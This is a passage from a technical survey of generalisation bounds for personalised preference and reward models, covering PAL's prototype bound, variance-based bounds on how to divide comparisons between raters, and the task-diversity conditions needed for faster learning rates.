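As with half-spaces, comparing two upper bounds can't settle whether sharing reduces the data needed. An impossibility result gives better evidence for prototypes. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, studied users whose ideal points are unrelated. If each user makes at most $D$ comparisons between items in general position, their answers contain no information about the shared distance. This holds even with infinitely many users, and even if each answer gives the exact difference in distance.

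In the proof, $M$ is fixed and each answer is one linear equation in the user's pseudo-ideal point $v$. A user who has answered $D$ or fewer questions supplies at most $D$ equations for $D$ unknowns, and for items in general position these always have a solution. So every candidate for $M$ fits every user's answers perfectly, given suitable ideal points. Adding another user doesn't help, because that user adds $D$ new unknowns, which can be chosen to fit the new answers.

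Prototypes remove this freedom. With $K=2$, a user who answers 20 questions supplies 20 equations but adds only one unknown, since the two weights sum to one. Once there are enough users to determine the prototypes as well, a wrong $M$ will generally be inconsistent with some answers. Uniform draws from the sphere are in general position with probability one, so the impossibility result would apply in Chen and colleagues' setting if users had unrelated ideal points. That result concerns recovering the distance, which is a stricter aim than predicting answers, but it shows that the assumption about users changes what can be learned from the data.

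There are other ways to reduce the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues recover the distance from few answers per user when the items fall into low-dimensional groups, such as product categories. Canal and colleagues consider a distance of rank $r$, where everybody ignores all but $r$ directions of the embedding. About $r$ comparisons per user are then enough. Their proof needs on the order of $D^2$ users, though they believe about $D$ would be enough. A low-rank distance limits which differences between responses anyone can care about, while prototypes allow all $D$ directions to matter but limit how people's ideals can vary.

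All of these results assume that people share one distance. Canal and colleagues tested this with 48 people who had judged pairs of 37 colours, each described by three numbers for lightness and hue. A learned distance predicted the answers much better than ordinary distance, even though colour scientists had designed the colour space so that ordinary distance would match perceived difference. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, one distance for everybody predicted slightly better than a separate distance for each person. With more pairs, separate distances appeared to predict better. This suggests that people differ in how they weigh colour differences, and that a common distance is a useful approximation when each person has given few answers. Separate distances need unusually few answers to learn in three dimensions, so for language embeddings, which have many more dimensions, sharing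 should remain better up to a larger number of answers per person.

### The theorem for unseen users

For a newcomer, $M$ and $Q$ stay fixed, and $w$ minimises the average loss on the newcomer's $m$ comparisons. As in the general theorem, $m$ has to be the same for newcomers and training users. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most

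$$\underbrace{18L\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_M^2+K^2\zeta_v^2}{N}}}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{3L\sqrt{\frac{K\zeta_v^2}{Dm}}}_{\text{fitting}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{8\log(4/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

With $\zeta_M=D$ and $\zeta_v=\sqrt D$, this simplifies to

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac Km}\right).$$

The representation term no longer falls as $m$ grows, for the same reason as in the general theorem. Nearly all of it comes from the learned distance. With $D=768$ and $K=2$, $M$ accounts for 99.5% of $D^2+DK^2$, and the prototypes contribute less than $M$ until $K=28$. A model without a learned distance would not have the $D^2$ part.

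The theorem compares the trained model with an oracle that uses the best $M$ and $Q$ for the whole population and assigns each user their best weights. This oracle is the benchmark of Maurer and colleagues, applied to prototypes.

The paper's notation is confusing here because it uses one symbol for the risk with fitted weights and, in the last step of the proof, for the oracle's risk. The bound holds on either reading, since the oracle's risk can't be higher than the risk of the same $M$ and $Q$ with fitted weights.

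### How the proof differs from the general one

Chen and colleagues follow the general proof with its four differences, and change the two steps that depend on the model.

One step of the proof compares Gaussian processes. When we replace one trained model with another, a user's error can change because of the distance $M$ or the prototypes $Q$. The inequality $(a+b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2)$ separates the two effects but introduces a factor of $\sqrt2$. The comparison process can then use one random number per comparison for $M$ and $K$ more for $Q$. Because items have length 1, the expected best fit to this noise is at most $2\zeta_M\sqrt{Nm}$ for $M$ and $2K\zeta_v\sqrt{Nm}$ for $Q$. Dividing by $N\sqrt m$ cancels $m$ and gives the representation term. Multiplying the constants in the displayed steps gives $4\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 10. The constant in the theorem is 18, and no step in the proof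 accounts for the difference.

The other step bounds how far the newcomer's weights can overfit $m$ answers. Let $\sigma_j$ be random signs. The gap between the newcomer's risk and training error is, on average, at most

$$\frac{2L}{m}\;\mathbb E\sup_{w}\sum_{j=1}^m\sigma_j\Big(x_{j,l}^\top Mx_{j,l}-x_{j,r}^\top Mx_{j,r}+(x_{j,l}-x_{j,r})^\top Qw\Big).$$

The quadratic part doesn't contain $w$, so it is the same for all weights and averages to zero when multiplied by the random signs. The fitting term therefore doesn't include $\zeta_M$, and a more complicated learned distance doesn't make the new user's weights harder to fit.

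Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the vector $w$ has length at most 1. The supremum is therefore at most the length of $\sum_j\sigma_jQ^\top(x_{j,l}-x_{j,r})$. This is where the uniform items come in. A uniform point on the unit sphere has an average squared component of $1/D$ in every direction, and the difference between two independent points has twice that, $2/D$. The expected squared length of the sum is then $m\cdot\frac2D$ times the sum of the squared entries of $Q$, which is at most $K\zeta_v^2$. Taking the root and multiplying by $2L/m$ gives

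$$2\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{\frac{K\zeta_v^2}{Dm}},$$

and rounding $2\sqrt2$ up to 3 gives the fitting term. The $D$ in the denominator cancels against $\zeta_v^2=D$, which leaves $K/m$.

The factors of $D$ cancel because a random pair of items differs very little along any one direction. A prototype's column in $Q$ may have length $\sqrt D$, which is about 28 for $D=768$, but the prototype typically contributes only about $\sqrt2$ to a user's reward gap, whatever the value of $D$. The fitting term depends on the size of these contributions, which the assumption of uniform items keeps constant as $D$ grows.

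In real comparisons, a rater normally sees two responses to the same prompt. The item $x$ includes the prompt, so two independent draws from the sphere would be responses to different prompts. Embeddings also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variation lay in 10 of 768 directions and $\zeta_v$ stayed at $\sqrt{768}$, the bound on the squared length would be 77 times larger, and so would the number of comparisons needed. But a column of length $\sqrt{10}$ would then already produce reward gaps of the usual size, and setting $\zeta_v = \sqrt{10}$ returns the term to $\sqrt{K/m}$.

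Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, one can't get this bound by applying the results of Maurer and colleagues directly, particularly the fitting term. That seems too cautious as far as the rate is concerned. We can treat the quadratic part as one more component of the representation, with a personal weight that is always 1. The general theorem then applies with a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$ for the personal part. For uniform items and $\zeta_M=D$, the average square of the extra component is less than 4, and the average squares of the other components add up to at most $2K$. With $L=1$, the fitting term is

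$$\sqrt{\frac{2\pi(2K+4)}{m}},$$

which also has the order $\sqrt{K/m}$. For $K=2$ it is $7.1/\sqrt m$, compared with $4.2/\sqrt m$ in Theorem 2. Maurer and colleagues had in fact already obtained $B\sqrt{K/(Dm)}$ for linear representations of uniform inputs, with $B$ growing like $\sqrt D$. The tailored proof improves the constant and shows that the distance plays no part in overfitting. The more important novelty is the setting: Chen and colleagues gave the first guarantee for new users in the ideal point model.

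### Putting numbers in

Suppose a company wants the representation term to be at most 0.1, which is already a substantial error on a loss between 0 and 1. With $K=2$ and $L=1$, it needs this many training users:

| Embedding dimension $D$ | With the printed constant, 18 | With the constant from the displayed steps, about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.4 million | 3.2 million |
| 768 | 19 billion | 6.0 billion |
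| 4,096 | 544 billion | 169 billion |

Chen and colleagues' simulations use two sizes, the larger of which is 16 dimensions. For an embedding of ordinary size, the printed bound requires more than twice as many training users as there are people on Earth. With 1,000 training users and $D=768$, the representation term is 438.

The fitting term is less extreme. It doesn't depend on $D$, and for $K=2$ it takes these values:

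| Comparisons from the newcomer | Fitting term |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.42 |
| 1,800 | 0.10 |

Twenty comparisons is a realistic number for a new user, but few people would answer 1,800 to personalise an assistant. With twenty, the theorem would guarantee only that the new user's risk is at most 0.95 above the oracle's, even if the company had learned the shared part perfectly from an unlimited number of people. If the oracle's risk is 0.05 or more, this guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1.

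The confidence term is the same as in the general theorem. For the ten training raters in Chen and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries, it is 1.9 at $\delta=0.05$.

These figures also assume small rewards. If the shared distance is Euclidean up to scale, the quadratic part of the reward gap is zero, because all items have the same length. For a user who matches one prototype exactly and never gives an inconsistent answer, the gap is then roughly normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The truncated hinge loss is positive whenever the gap is smaller than 1, so it averages about 0.27 even though every prediction is correct. Tripling the limits $\zeta_M$ and $\zeta_v$ would allow a loss of about 0.09, but it would also triple the representation and fitting terms. Reaching 0.1 in each would then take nine times as many users and nine times as many comparisons.

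### Where the bound is loose

The case $K=1$ shows that the fitting term is too large. Every user then has the same ideal point, and the only possible weight is 1. A new user has nothing to fit, so overfitting is impossible, but the fitting term is still $3/\sqrt m$.

The cause is the step that uses only the length of $w$. The weights of a mixture fill a much smaller set than the ball of all vectors of length at most 1. The mixture that best matches random noise puts all its weight on the prototype that matches the noise best. We therefore need the expected maximum of $K$ noisy sums, which grows only like $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

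Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2013), in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning*, used this fact for a closely related model. Their tasks are combinations of $K$ shared vectors, called atoms, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most a fixed amount. The fitting term in their learning-to-learn bound contains $2+\ln K$ where the bound for weights of limited length has $K$. Their model has no learned distance, and the bound depends on the largest variance in the newcomer's own sample, which is far above $1/D$ when $m$ is small. For uniform items, however, we can apply the same reasoning inside the proof of Chen and colleagues, where it gives

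$$4L\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_v^2\ln K}{Dm}}.$$

This is zero for $K=1$, as it should be. With the usual sizes and $L=1$, the number of comparisons that brings the fitting term down to 0.1 changes as follows:

| Prototypes $K$ | Theorem 2 | With $\ln K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 3,700 |
| 50 | 45,000 | 6,300 |

The improvement is modest for two prototypes and large for fifty. The bound concerns only predictions, and several mixtures may make similar predictions, so the improvement doesn't mean that a few answers can locate a user among fifty prototypes.

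The representation term may also be loose in its dependence on $K$. Maurer and colleagues get the same factor of $K/\sqrt N$ in their 2013 paper and suspect that it is an artefact of the proof. They think $\sqrt{K/N}$ is plausibly the right rate. For PAL, this would change $D^2+DK^2$ to $D^2+DK$, which hardly matters with few prototypes because the $D^2$ term from the distance dominates.

The $D^2$ comes from allowing any distance within the size limit. With $D=768$, $M$ has 295,296 separate entries. A good embedding may already be close to a space where ordinary distance works, and training may only have to adjust a small part of it. If the distance were known in advance, the printed formula would require about 100 million users instead of 19 billion. That is still far too many to be useful, so the size of the class of distances explains only part of the gap between the bound and practice.

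### Using a bound that exceeds 1

In simulations by Chen and colleagues with five prototypes, the model predicted the preferences of new users who had answered 40 comparisons about as well as those of seen users. With 40 comparisons, the fitting term is 1.06. The bound's numerical value can't explain this result, but its form is still informative.

The most useful property of the bound is that its fitting term does not depend on $D$. If a 4,096-dimensional embedding replaces a 768-dimensional one, the representation term becomes about five times larger, and returning it to its original size would take 28 times as many training users. The fitting term stays the same, as long as personal reward gaps stay the same size. A richer embedding should therefore not require newcomers to answer more questions, provided that there are enough training users to learn the shared part. If each newcomer had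 a separate ideal point with $D$ free numbers, the corresponding term would grow by a factor of 2.3. A researcher can test this by changing the embedding and measuring how accuracy rises with the number of answers.

The rates also indicate diminishing returns within each term. A newcomer has to answer four times as many questions to halve the fitting term. Going from 5 to 20 questions therefore halves it, as does going from 20 to 80, but the first step brings twice the absolute reduction.

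Comparing one term with another is much riskier, because the two terms overestimate the true errors by very different, unknown factors. With 1,000 training users and $D=768$, the representation term is 438 and the fitting term at 20 answers is 0.95, but this doesn't mean the company should spend its whole budget on recruiting training users and never ask a new user more than 20 questions. For the same reason, a company can't use the theorem to choose the number of prototypes.

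Even the rates are only upper bounds. The change from $K$ to $\ln K$ shows that a better argument can alter the form of a term and not just its constant. Only a lower bound can show that new users need a certain number of comparisons. Canal and colleagues provide one for users without prototypes, who must each supply at least $D$ exact measurements for their ideal points to be determined. The contrast between $K$ and $D$ therefore has support beyond the two upper bounds, but the claim that the number of training users must grow like $D^2$ has no similar support.

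Some multi-task bounds do work as numbers. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, obtained them by measuring the trained models instead of the class from which training chose them. Their method builds every task's network from a few shared components, much as PAL builds users from prototypes. In one experiment on images of digits, 950 trained numbers were enough to describe 30 networks with 21,840 parameters each, at 90% of the accuracy of networks trained separately. If $b$ is the number of bits needed to write down all the trained models, the gap between risk and training error is at most

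$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2Nm}}.$$

For a preference model with 1,000 users and 45 comparisons each, the bound depends heavily on how far the model can be compressed. Storing a full 768-dimensional distance with 32 bits per entry takes 9.4 million bits, which makes the bound at least 8.5. If 4,000 bits were enough for the shared part and 4 bits for each user's weights, the bound would be 0.25. This formula covers only the tasks in the training set, so for preferences it would give a guarantee for seen users but not for new users.

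## Many raters or many comparisons from each

A company that can pay for 3,000 comparisons might ask 100 people for 30 each, or 3,000 people for one each. The new-user bounds of Maurer and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are little help with this choice, because their representation terms depend only on the number of training users. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that depends on both the number of users and the number of comparisons from each. They treat the personalised model as a single predictor whose inputs are the user, the prompt and the two responses, and bound the gap between its average loss on the training data and its risk.

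### Two kinds of variance

Take a predictor that was fixed before anyone collected the data. Each rater (training user) gives $m$ comparisons, and the predictor has some average loss on them. These $N$ averages are independent of each other, and by the law of total variance each has variance

$$\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}+V_{\text{between}},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid \text{user})\big],\quad V_{\text{between}}=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\ell\mid \text{user}]\big).$$

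The within-user variance measures how much the loss varies across comparisons by the same rater. The between-user variance measures how much the expected loss varies across raters. Collecting more comparisons from each rater averages out the within-user variance but leaves the between-user variance unchanged.

In the earlier example, 51% of users prefer the first of two responses. A predictor that always picks the first response has a 0–1 loss of 0 when the user agrees and 1 otherwise. If 51% of users always choose the first response and the rest never do, the loss is constant for each user, so $V_{\text{within}}=0$ and $V_{\text{between}}$ is about 0.25. A second answer from the same rater then adds no information. If instead every user chooses the first response 51% of the time, $V_{\text{within}}$ is about 0.25 and $V_{\text{between}}=0$, so a second answer from the same rater is as informative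 as an answer from a new one.

Both variances measure variation in the predictor's loss, so a personalised model that predicts every user equally well has no between-user variance, however much its users' tastes differ.

Proposition 1 puts this variance into Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but gives smaller errors when the variance is small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the predictor's risk and its training error is at most

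$$\frac{1}{3N}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,gN\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac2\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, a within-user variance of 0.1 and a between-user variance of 0.02, the bound for 100 raters is 0.107 with one comparison each and 0.056 with 30 each. Even unlimited comparisons can't bring it below 0.053, because the 100 raters may be unusually easy or hard to predict, and more comparisons from the same raters can't correct that. As the number of raters $N$ grows, the bound goes to zero at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the number of comparisons per rater $m$.

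For 1,000 raters with 30 comparisons each, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.043, while Proposition 1, which uses the variance, gives 0.014.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With the same variances, the company could divide its 3,000 comparisons as follows:

| Raters $N$ | Comparisons from each $m$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.021 |
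| 3,000 | 1 | 0.018 |

The last row is the best. Barreto and colleagues show that one comparison per rater always minimises the bound for a fixed total $Nm$, but they note that recruiting so many people may not be feasible.

The table also shows how little the last step gains. Going from 1,000 raters to 3,000 lowers the bound by only 0.003, and recruiting costs money. If finding and instructing a rater costs as much as $a$ comparisons, a short calculation (which ignores the small terms in $g$) gives the cheapest number per rater as

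$$m\approx\sqrt{a\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}.$$

For $a=20$, this is 10. A budget that pays for 3,000 raters with one comparison each would also pay for 2,100 raters with ten each, which would lower the bound from 0.018 to 0.011.

Some public data already come close to one answer per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

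### What single answers cannot reveal

A company needs both variances to use the formula for $m$, but it can't separate them if every rater answers only once. Two answers per rater are enough, because the covariance between a rater's two losses equals $V_{\text{between}}$.

The same is true of the preferences themselves. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study a question that many anonymous people answer once each. An even split could then mean two opposed camps, a population of coin-flippers, or people who have no preference and chose only because the form made them. If $z$ is again the chance that a given person prefers the first response, asking the same people twice separates the first two cases:

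$$\Pr(\text{two people disagree})-\Pr(\text{one person gives two different answers})=2\,\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

If people are split into two opposed camps of equal size, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the variance is 0.25. If everyone flips a coin, two people still disagree half the time, but each person also contradicts themselves half the time, so the variance is zero. To detect the third case, the form has to let people decline to choose.

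The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their taste. Someone who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, which makes disagreement look more stable than it is. A company could reduce this problem by asking the two questions a few weeks apart.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for rewards. Without information about who gave which answer, no method that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between users.

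Collecting one answer from each user can even favour the wrong response for the population as a whole. Suppose one user in four prefers response A by a reward gap of 4, and the other three prefer B by a gap of 1. A is ahead by 0.25 on average, but the Bradley–Terry model implies that it wins only 45% of comparisons. Single answers from more users would only make the estimate of that 45% more precise. Aiyer and Shao show that, in the worst case, each person must give more than one repeated answer, but the number needed grows only like $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average reward that the ranking must detect. Their analysis assumes that reward gaps are comparable between people, which a company may not be willing to accept.

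### From one predictor to a whole class

Like Hoeffding's inequality, Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a model that training has selected for its low loss. Proposition 2 covers the whole class $\mathcal C$ through its covering number $|\mathcal C_\alpha|$, the size of the smallest set of predictors that comes within $\alpha$ in loss of every member. Bernstein's inequality then has to hold for every predictor in that set at once, which replaces $g$ with $g_\alpha=\ln(2|\mathcal C_\alpha|/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of the trained predictor is at most

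$$2\inf_\alpha\left\{\frac{1}{3N}\left[g_\alpha+\sqrt{g_\alpha^2+18\,g_\alpha N\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right]+2\alpha\right\}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ lowers the last term but requires a larger set. The variances now belong to the predictor in the class whose average loss per rater varies most. (The main text of the paper defines them by the largest total variance, which can select a different predictor, but the proof uses the right one.)

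The bound grows slowly with the number of predictors in the class. With 1,000 raters, 30 comparisons from each, and the same variances as before, the bound at $\alpha=0.01$ is 0.11 for a million predictors and 0.14 for a trillion.

The difficulty is that realistic classes can be vastly larger. Proposition 3 gives a limit that holds for any class:

$$|\mathcal C_\alpha|\le\left(\frac1\alpha\right)^{|\mathcal H||\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2},$$

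where $|\mathcal H|$, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of possible users, prompts and responses. The exponent counts the cells of a table with one entry for every user, prompt and pair of responses. With 1,000 users, 100 prompts and 10 responses, there are 10 million cells. If each rater gives one comparison, the bound falls below 1 only after about 95 million comparisons, more than nine for every cell. By then the company could simply look up most answers.

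For language models, the exponent is too large to be useful. Barreto and colleagues allow responses of up to 1,525 tokens (words or parts of words), and even a vocabulary of two tokens would allow more than $10^{459}$ responses. Proposition 3 is this weak because it assumes no connection between the cells, so learning Ana's opinion of one response reveals nothing about any other response or person.

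Proposition 4 avoids counting cells by restricting the class. The model is now a logistic regression on the concatenated embeddings of the user, the prompt and the responses. The embeddings have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most $W$. With $g=\ln(6/\delta)$, the excess risk is at most

$$\frac{2W}{\sqrt N}+3\sqrt{\frac{g}{2N}}+\frac{1}{3N}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,gN\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right].$$

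The first term comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. The variances are those of the best predictor in the class, not the most variable one. For 1,000 raters, 30 comparisons each and $W=1$, the three terms are 0.063, 0.147 and 0.017. The total of 0.23 is informative, but only the smallest term depends on $m$. Raising $m$ from one to infinity would lower the total by less than a tenth.

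Taken literally, however, this class can't personalise its predictions. A linear function of concatenated embeddings adds a user part to a response part, so Ana's part is the same whichever responses she sees and can express only a tendency to choose the response that comes first. A personalised model has to multiply user features by response features, as a reward-feature model does. The proof requires only that the model be linear in its trained weights, so it would also cover such products if their lengths are at most 1 and the features are fixed before training. It doesn't cover a representation learned from the comparisons.

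### Why one answer can't train a personalised model

The advice to take one comparison per rater comes from bounds that treat the predictor, or the class, as given. In a reward-feature model with free personal weights, one comparison per rater provides no information for learning the representation. Suppose a rater's only comparison has feature difference $\delta_1$, the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The weights $w=c\,\delta_1$ predict the answer correctly for any $c>0$, and the loss approaches zero as $c$ grows. This holds for every representation in which the two responses differ, so the loss gives no basis for choosing among them. A penalty on large weights would favour some representations over others, but training could reduce the penalty just by making the features larger.

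More generally, $K$ weights can nearly always fit up to $K$ answers from one person perfectly. Aliakbarpour and colleagues found the same limit for half-spaces, where it takes at least $K+2$ examples per task to reveal a bad representation. Comparisons need only $K+1$ because the model has no constant term. With a single component, two answers are enough to reveal a bad feature, since they may require weights of opposite sign.

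In the bound of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, the number of tasks for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $DK^2\,(c\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{K+2}$, where $c$ is a constant. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, each additional component multiplies the number of tasks by at least $23c$. Under this bound, collecting fewer answers per person therefore takes very many people unless $K$ is tiny.

Barreto and colleagues handle personal weights by making adaptation part of the model. To predict one of Ana's answers, the model first draws $m'$ of her other comparisons and fits her weights to them. If the model is also trained this way, Proposition 2 bounds its error on new users after adaptation.

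Folding also makes the class much smaller, since it no longer contains separate weights for everyone in the population. A model with $d$ shared parameters has a covering number of very roughly $(1/\alpha)^d$. For six-component LoRe, which has 24,576 parameters, and the variances above, the bound falls below 1 at about 140,000 raters with 30 comparisons each. That is still many raters, but far fewer than the billions that Chen and colleagues' bound requires for an ordinary embedding. The estimate assumes that a small change in the representation changes the fitted weights only slightly, which probably requires a penalty on large weights.

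A rater in folded training must supply $m'$ comparisons for fitting and at least one more for scoring the prediction. If newcomers will answer ten questions, the minimum is eleven per rater, and a budget of 3,000 then pays for 272 raters. The minimum isn't the best choice either. The ten fitting answers act like a recruiting cost, so the earlier formula with $a=10$ recommends scoring about seven answers per rater:

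| Answers used for fitting | Answers scored | Raters | Bound for a fixed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 272 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 7 | 176 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.057 |

These figures keep the variances at 0.1 and 0.02. In practice the between-user variance would be somewhat higher, because all of a rater's scored answers share the same fitted weights and therefore the same fitting errors.

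Folding changes the benchmark for excess risk. In the earlier example, Maurer and colleagues would compare the learned representation's risk of 0.27 with the benchmark of 0.20. The folded bound instead compares it with 0.24, the risk of the best representation when its weights are also estimated from $m'$ answers. The excess risk is then only 0.03, and the bound doesn't show how much a newcomer would gain from answering more questions.

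Ordinary joint training doesn't meet the condition, because it fits each rater's weights to the same answers it scores. Barreto and colleagues train jointly in their experiments, with about 3,200 simulated comparisons from each of 60 raters. The method in *One Adapts to Any* is closer to folding, since it fits on one part of a user's data and scores on the rest. But with 100 training pairs per Reddit user, it fits on 10 pairs during training and 50 for new users, and the folded bound would require these two numbers to match.

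*How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* (Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) also favours a moderate number of examples per task when training includes a separate fitting step. The paper studies a method that adapts all of a model's parameters to each task by gradient steps. For linear regression with a large budget, it proves that the best number of examples per task is proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the budget. Any extra budget should therefore go to new tasks. The best number is higher when labels are noisy relative to the differences between tasks, much as the formula above increases with $V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}$.

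In their experiments on two sets of images, the best number of images per task settled at about 35 for one set and 50 for the other. If the result carries over to reward-feature models, where adaptation changes only $K$ weights, the best number of comparisons per rater should grow with $K$, not with embedding size. This is a guess, because their theorem concerns squared error, not choices between responses.

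### When a single reward does better

Let $\mathcal C_0$ be a class of predictors that ignore who the user is, and let $\mathcal C$ be a larger class that contains $\mathcal C_0$ and also includes predictors that can tell users apart. If everyone has the same preferences, the best predictor in $\mathcal C$ is already in $\mathcal C_0$, so the larger class can't lower the best achievable risk. But its covering number and maximum variance are at least as large, so the bound of Barreto and colleagues generally gets worse. A higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error, but a higher error is to be expected here because the extra freedom can only fit noise.

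They also assume that the between-user variance of $\mathcal C_0$ is zero in this case. This holds only if users have the same tastes and bring the same kinds of prompts, because a model may predict answers on some subjects better than on others.

When users disagree, the larger class lowers the best achievable risk. It can also turn some between-user variance into within-user variance, which helps if each rater gives many comparisons. Whether personalisation improves on a single reward then depends on the amount of data. Suppose the best single reward has a risk of 0.30 and the best personalised model 0.25. Suppose also that their excess risks are 0.02 and 0.14 at $N = 100$ raters, and that both fall as $1/\sqrt N$. The single reward is then better at 100 raters, with a total risk of 0.32 against 0.39, but the personalised model is better above about 600.

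The results in *One Adapts to Any* fit this account. On PRISM, where each user supplies only about three conversations for training, a single Bradley–Terry reward predicted unseen users' choices with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for LoRe and 61.4% for PAL. On Reddit TLDR, with 100 pairs from each training user and 50 from each new one, LoRe scored 68.6%, the single reward 67.8% and PAL 65.9%. LoRe's lead over the single reward is smaller than the variation between random splits of the users.

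## Faster rates when users differ in every direction

The representation term in Maurer and colleagues' new-user bound does not improve with $m$. In several later theorems, this term falls with the total number of comparisons, $Nm$, provided that one representation describes everybody's preferences exactly and the training users' weights vary in every direction of that representation.

### Why random draws are not enough

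Suppose 51% of users care only about warmth and 49% only about brevity, and the model has a single component. Warmth is the better choice because it serves more people. But in a random sample of 1,000 users, brevity users outnumber warmth users about a quarter of the time, and training then picks brevity. More comparisons from the same users can't correct this error.

With two components, the same representation is best for everyone, and every comparison is evidence about it. Learning theorists call this condition *realisability*, meaning that some representation in the class, with suitable weights for each user, gives the true probability of every answer. Answers can still be noisy. Maurer and colleagues don't assume realisability.

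Du and colleagues point out that realisability alone improves the limit only from $1/\sqrt N$ to $1/N$, and increasing $m$ still doesn't help. If one user in 1,000 cares about humour, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of including no such user, however many comparisons each user provides.

### How a direction goes unlearned

Task diversity rules this case out. Let $W$ be the $K\times N$ matrix whose columns are the training users' true weights, and let $\sigma_K(W)$ be its smallest singular value. Define

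$$\nu=\frac{\sigma_K(W)^2}{N}=\min_{\|u\|=1}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle w_i,u\rangle^2 .$$

This is the average squared weight that users give to the direction they care about least. If every weight vector has length 1, the averages along $K$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so $\nu$ is at most $1/K$. Du and colleagues assume that $\nu$ is at least a constant fraction of this maximum.

Take $K=2$, with warmth and brevity as the true components. For simplicity, let their values be uncorrelated with variance 1. Suppose training recovers warmth correctly, but the second learned component is a mixture of brevity and formality, at an angle $\theta$ from true brevity. For a user with weight $b$ on brevity, the squared error in reward gaps is then at least $b^2\sin^2\theta$, even with the best possible weights. For a newcomer who cares only about brevity, the error is $\sin^2\theta$.

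| Training users' weights (warmth, brevity) | $\nu$ | Newcomer's error divided by average training error |
|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half (0.995, 0.1), half (0.995, −0.1) | 0.01 | 100 |
| All (1, 0) | 0 | No limit |

In the middle row, the newcomer's error can be 0.5, half the variance of their true reward gap, even when the average training error is 0.005. In the top row, the same training error would limit the newcomer's error to 0.01. In the bottom row, the training users' answers contain no information about the second component, so no method can recover it, as Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) note in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*.

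More data can make up for a small but nonzero $\nu$. A lower bound in the same paper shows that, for some sets of users, every method has an error in $\sin\theta$ of at least order $1/\sqrt{\nu Nm}$. For this bound to be equally small, the users in the middle row must supply 50 times as many comparisons as those in the top row.

A company can't estimate $\nu$ directly from its fitted weights. If every user's true weights are (1, 0), the spare component of a two-component model will fit noise, and the fitted weights will vary in both directions. Reducing $K$ to 1 makes the training users satisfy the diversity condition trivially, but the model then can't represent the preferences of a new user who cares about brevity.

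Random recruitment usually produces diverse users if the population is diverse and the sample is large. Du and colleagues give the example of weights drawn from a Gaussian with similar variance in all directions. But if one user in ten cares about humour, a company that recruits 20 annotators at random has a 12% chance of getting none who do. The faster theorems assume this doesn't happen, so they don't account for that risk.

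### Rates for numerical ratings

The cleanest results concern users who give numerical ratings instead of comparisons. In the main theorem of Du and colleagues, a rating is a weighted sum of $K$ linear features of the input plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. Both training and adaptation minimise squared error. Up to constants and logarithms, the newcomer's excess risk is at most

$$s^2\left(\frac{KD}{c\,Nm}+\frac{K}{m'}\right).$$

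Each fraction is a number of unknowns divided by a number of ratings. All $Nm$ training ratings help to estimate the representation's $KD$ parameters, while the newcomer's $K$ weights are estimated from the newcomer's own $m'$ ratings. The fractions have no square roots because the excess risk in squared error is a squared distance from the truth.

With 20 training users, 3,750 ratings each, $K=2$, $D=768$ and $c=1$, the first fraction is 0.02. For a new user with 50 ratings, the second is 0.04. Doubling $m$ would halve the first fraction.

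The constant $c$ measures how well the training users' inputs cover the newcomer's. If the newcomer's inputs have ten times the variance of the training users' inputs in some direction, $c$ is at most 0.1. So the training users' inputs must vary as well as their tastes. If every training user asks about cooking, the theorem's guarantee may be weak for a newcomer who asks about tax law, even one with the same tastes.

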